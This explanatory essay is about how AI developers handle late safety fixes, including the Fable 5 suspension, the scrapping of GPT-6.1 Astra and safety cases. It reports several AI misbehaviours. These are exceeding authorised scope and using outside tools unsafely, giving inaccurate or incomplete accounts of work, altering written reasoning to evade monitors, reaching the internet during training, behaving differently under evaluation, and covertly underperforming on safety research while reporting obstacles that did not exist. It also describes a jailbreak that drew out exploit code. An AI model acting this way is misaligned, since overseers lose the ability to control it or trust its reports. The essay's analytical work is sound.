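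A monitor has to recognise the fault, which is harder if the model can change its written reasoning. Financial Express reports that Astra followed instructions to modify its reasoning 60.9 per cent of the time when that reasoning was about 1,000 tokens long, compared with 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of Astra's successful simulated attacks contained no written reasoning.

Someone also has to act on the monitor's alert. When a model in training reached the internet on 20 September, the monitor alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, but the company did not stop the run until about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. IT之家 reports that OpenAI has since built a control that can halt a research model within 35 seconds of a stop command.

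### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off all users. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify software vulnerabilities, and in one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the vulnerabilities minor and previously known. The company later reported that weaker models could find them too, and that every model it tried could write the same demonstration.

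Anthropic's fix, described in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), was a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. That figure covers only the attack the classifier was meant to stop. CAISI's tests of the old and new safeguards are better evidence, but Anthropic reports only that CAISI's researchers found both sets extraordinarily strong. It doesn't say how many new attacks they tried or how long they spent.

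The fix might also stop some attacks that nobody has tried. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block a margin of probably harmless requests that look somewhat like harmful ones. Many jailbreaks get only slightly past a safeguard, so with a wide margin they reach only harmless material, though a universal jailbreak would still get through.

Because of this safety margin, the new classifier blocks more harmless coding and debugging requests, which then go to the older Claude Opus 4.8. A group called BridgeMind reran its tests after the model's return and found that debugging scores fell from 86.2 to 25.9 and refactoring scores (for reorganising code without changing what it does) fell from 73.6 to 38.4, according to IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'*. BridgeMind blamed the switch to Opus 4.8. Nobody had independently confirmed the figures, but they illustrate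 how a filter can make a product worse without changing the model's weights.

It is unclear how much the classifier contributed to Fable 5's return. CyberScoop describes weeks of negotiation, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model. The government, rather than Anthropic, made the decision to suspend it.

Anthropic complained that nobody had an agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. It has begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, based on four criteria: how much the jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it enables, how little work an attacker needs to use it, and how easily others can find it. A scale like this could help a developer decide whether an imperfect patch is good enough to release. An agent that deletes tests would need different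 criteria, such as how often the fault occurs, whether the user would notice, and whether anyone can undo the damage.

### Why OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what work it had done. Mint, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the model sometimes continued without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of its actions.

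CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", or giving up when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 was less lazy than earlier models. The reinforcement learning that makes a model persistent may also teach it to bypass obstacles it should respect, though OpenAI has not publicly established that this was the cause.

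The trade-off makes a hurried fix easy to misjudge. If the coding company penalises its agent for going beyond its permissions, the agent may learn to stop at the first difficulty. It would then leave impossible tests alone and score well on staying within its permissions, but it would also abandon jobs that needed only a second attempt. To check for this, the company would have to test the agent on a mix of impossible jobs and hard but possible ones. A good fix would reduce overreach on the impossible jobs without reducing the number of hard ones the agent finishes.

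OpenAI withdrew GPT-6.1, so it didn't have to show that a late patch had worked, but it then had to verify the successor. A developer that withdraws a model can keep the pre-trained base and repeat the reinforcement learning with different rewards. This removes whatever the model learned from the old reinforcement learning, which a patch might only cover up. It is risky if the developer hasn't found the reward that caused the overreach, because the new training may include it too. Even if the developer has found it, the new version needs a full set of tests, since new rewards can introduce new faults.

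### Did GPT-6.2 Astra repair the faults?

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, nearly two months after scrapping GPT-6.1, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes and criticises the new model's system card in his newsletter thezvi. According to the card, GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, particularly those for agents, "but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work."

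Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, reports that GPT-6.1 was more likely than earlier models to go beyond what it was supposed to do. If GPT-6.2 does about as well as GPT-6 on tests of this behavior, it probably doesn't share that regression, which is mildly good news. But GPT-6 is a low standard, because it carried out unsanctioned attacks in AISI's simulation.

The reporting fault seems at best partly fixed. If an agent knows why a job didn't fully succeed but leaves this out of its report, it misleads the user much as GPT-6.1 did. GPT-6.2 may do this less than GPT-6.1, but we can't tell from the comparison with GPT-6. OpenAI would have to publish results for 6.1 and 6.2 on the same tests.

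GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, which makes equal scores harder to interpret. Suppose GPT-6 recognised 60 per cent of tests, and misbehaved in 1 per cent of those and in 6 per cent of the rest. Its overall rate would be 3 per cent. If GPT-6.2 recognised 80 per cent of tests and still misbehaved in 1 per cent of those, the same overall rate would mean that it misbehaved in 11 per cent of the rest:

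$$0.6 \times 1\% + 0.4 \times 6\% = 0.8 \times 1\% + 0.2 \times 11\% = 3\%$$

These figures are invented, but they show how an unchanged score could hide a large decline. Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading as models improve, so he takes similar scores as a sign of decline in the real models. He may be right, although OpenAI's study of warnings found that models can also behave worse in a test than in real use.

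He also suspects that GPT-6.2 Astra detected that it was being tested on biology and did worse as a result, deliberately or not. OpenAI's own results showed little progress since GPT-6 Astra, but an outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. Differences between the tests could explain this discrepancy equally well.

The card directly describes one late patch. OpenAI found that resistance to jailbreaks had weakened and adjusted both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests. A stricter boundary should stop some attacks for the same reason that Anthropic's wide margin does, but it may not restore whatever made the older model resistant. Mowshowitz considers the problem only partly mitigated. A fair retest would again need new jailbreaks and a count of needless refusals.

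OpenAI combined this patch with narrower access and more monitoring. At launch, it planned to give the version with fewer cybersecurity refusals only to a small, separately approved group. The release therefore depended on several protections, and OpenAI needed to argue that together they were enough.

### From claim to evidence

Such an argument is called a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy.

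The coding company's case might begin with the claim that its agent will lose tests in fewer than one job in 10,000. It could support this with two narrower claims:

- The agent tries to delete tests in at most one job in 2,000. The evidence is 6,000 unfamiliar jobs without a deletion.
- A monitor blocks nine out of ten attempts. The evidence is a trial in which engineers planted deletions for it to find.

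Together these give a rate of 1/2,000 × 1/10, or one job in 20,000, which is within the limit. The argument assumes that customers' jobs resemble the test jobs and that the agent's own deletions are as easy to spot as the planted ones.

If the fix is superficial, and the agent really deletes tests in one job in 20, customers will lose tests in one job in 200, which is fifty times the limit. Retraining might also teach the agent to disguise its deletions. If the monitor then caught only 40 per cent of them, customers would lose tests in 3 per cent of their jobs, 300 times the limit. The company included the monitor in case the fix failed, but here the fix itself would have made the monitor less effective.

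A company that can't verify the fix should leave it out of its safety argument and check whether the argument still holds. If the test folder is locked, the argument holds for deletion, since the agent can't delete the tests however often it tries. The lock can't prevent false reports, so the company would need other evidence about those or a more modest claim.

During research, OpenAI similarly relies mainly on isolating the model, because it can't yet fully rely on alignment. Alignment matters more once employees use the model for practical work, and more still when customers get it, because the model's access widens at each stage. An unverified alignment fix therefore weakens the argument that the model is safe most at the public release, when the developer has the least time left to check it. Before each new stage, reviewers ask whether the combined protections are sufficient for what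 the model can do and access.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring developers to have structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Its early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and incident investigation. Applying them during training would help with late fixes, because a developer that finds a fault halfway through a run has more time to look for its cause.

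OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can soon be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. When predicting how its next model will fail, a developer may have no equivalent of the long record of part failures that aircraft engineers can use.

### Who judges the case?

The developer usually writes the safety case, chooses the evidence, and decides whether the case is good enough. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. The committee is somewhat independent of the engineers, but it still belongs to the organisation that wants to sell the model. Jackson credits OpenAI for dropping GPT-6.1 but argues that a private company should not make that decision.

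California's attorney general makes the harsher allegation in a lawsuit that OpenAI's culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that he cites 80 incidents involving a loss of control. A court has yet to test these allegations.

OpenAI answered part of the objection on 16 November by signing agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look at alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in its post-training alignment tests. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will have six people working inside the company for four months to assess four claims:

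- Training did not reward the model for working against its developers.
- Strong tests and red teaming don't bring out such behaviour.
- The model hasn't attempted it during internal use.
- The model's reasoning would reveal it.

The claim about internal use depends on the claim about reasoning. If monitors can't detect the relevant reasoning, internal use may appear free of problems only because the monitors missed them. Breaking the case into claims lets an assessor see this weakness and look for other evidence, such as the model's actions.

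OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, even if it is evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask for cuts just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. It can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but says the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge to give outsiders the same access as employees. The arrangement also began too late for GPT-6.2, which OpenAI released in the month it started, long before Apollo's four months were over.

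### Is delay worth the cost?

The best argument for delay is that it gives a developer time to find out why a fault occurred. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had put its largest planned run on hold while it trained smaller models, checked its safeguards and gathered more evidence of alignment. Without such work, a developer would face the same decision after the pause.

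Whether a delay is worthwhile depends heavily on how the developer uses the time. Suppose, as an invented example, that a two-week delay would deprive the coding company's customers of 20,000 hours of useful help, while a superficial fix would leave them with 200,000 hours of repairs. The company thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that its fix is superficial. If two more weeks of testing would reveal a superficial fix 70 per cent of the time, the delay saves an expected 0.4 × 0.7 × 200,000 = 56,000 hours, and the company should wait. If the company would only repeat tests that reveal a superficial fix 10 per cent of the time, the delay saves an expected 8,000 hours and isn't worth it. The calculation leaves out irreparable harm, which would favour waiting.

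Delay also harms people who chose neither the risk nor the caution. Programmers lost access to Fable 5 for 19 days because of a technique that, according to Anthropic, gave attackers nothing new. Security teams may also lose a tool for finding flaws before criminals do. CBS News reports that opponents of a slowdown consider the dangers overstated and fear that restrictions would let China overtake the United States. The investor David Sacks thinks AI companies should manage safety risks themselves. His view is an argument against slowing the whole industry by law, but it is compatible with a company holding back one faulty model.

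A cautious company can also lose ground to less careful competitors. InfoCom reports that OpenAI paused its training without knowing whether other companies had comparable standards. OpenAI has since proposed that developers show they have adequate safeguards before a model crosses an agreed capability threshold. It wants the criteria for the first threshold to focus on how well people can monitor the model.

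One proposed measure of capability is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next part of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't check OpenAI's published figures, because they come from its internal code. A rival could therefore dispute whether it had reached the threshold.

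The risk inside the company is harder to weigh. Employees can still use a model that is withheld from the public, and its work may affect later models. The GPT-6.2 system card warns that a model could alter test results, produce unsuitable training data or give researchers misleading accounts of experiments, and that this might look like ordinary work. GPT-6.2's tendency to leave out known obstacles would be especially harmful inside the company, since researchers might base the next safety case on its reports.

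thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* reports that OpenAI's researchers noticed the model, during safety research, abandoning working solutions and reporting obstacles that didn't exist. In a controlled comparison, it met about 10 per cent of the hidden grading criteria when researchers presented a coding task as safety research, and about 16 per cent when they presented a matching task as capabilities work. The monitors didn't flag most of the sessions in which researchers had first seen the problem.

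Marcus Williams of OpenAI said there was no evidence that the model was doing this strategically. He thought it might find the tasks suspicious but not want to refuse openly. Telling it to be careful widened the gap by half. Whatever the reason, a company that uses such a model to investigate a fault may gain less from a delay than it expects. The company could give the work to an older model that doesn't behave this way, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, and restrict what the withheld model may do until the company has tested the fix.
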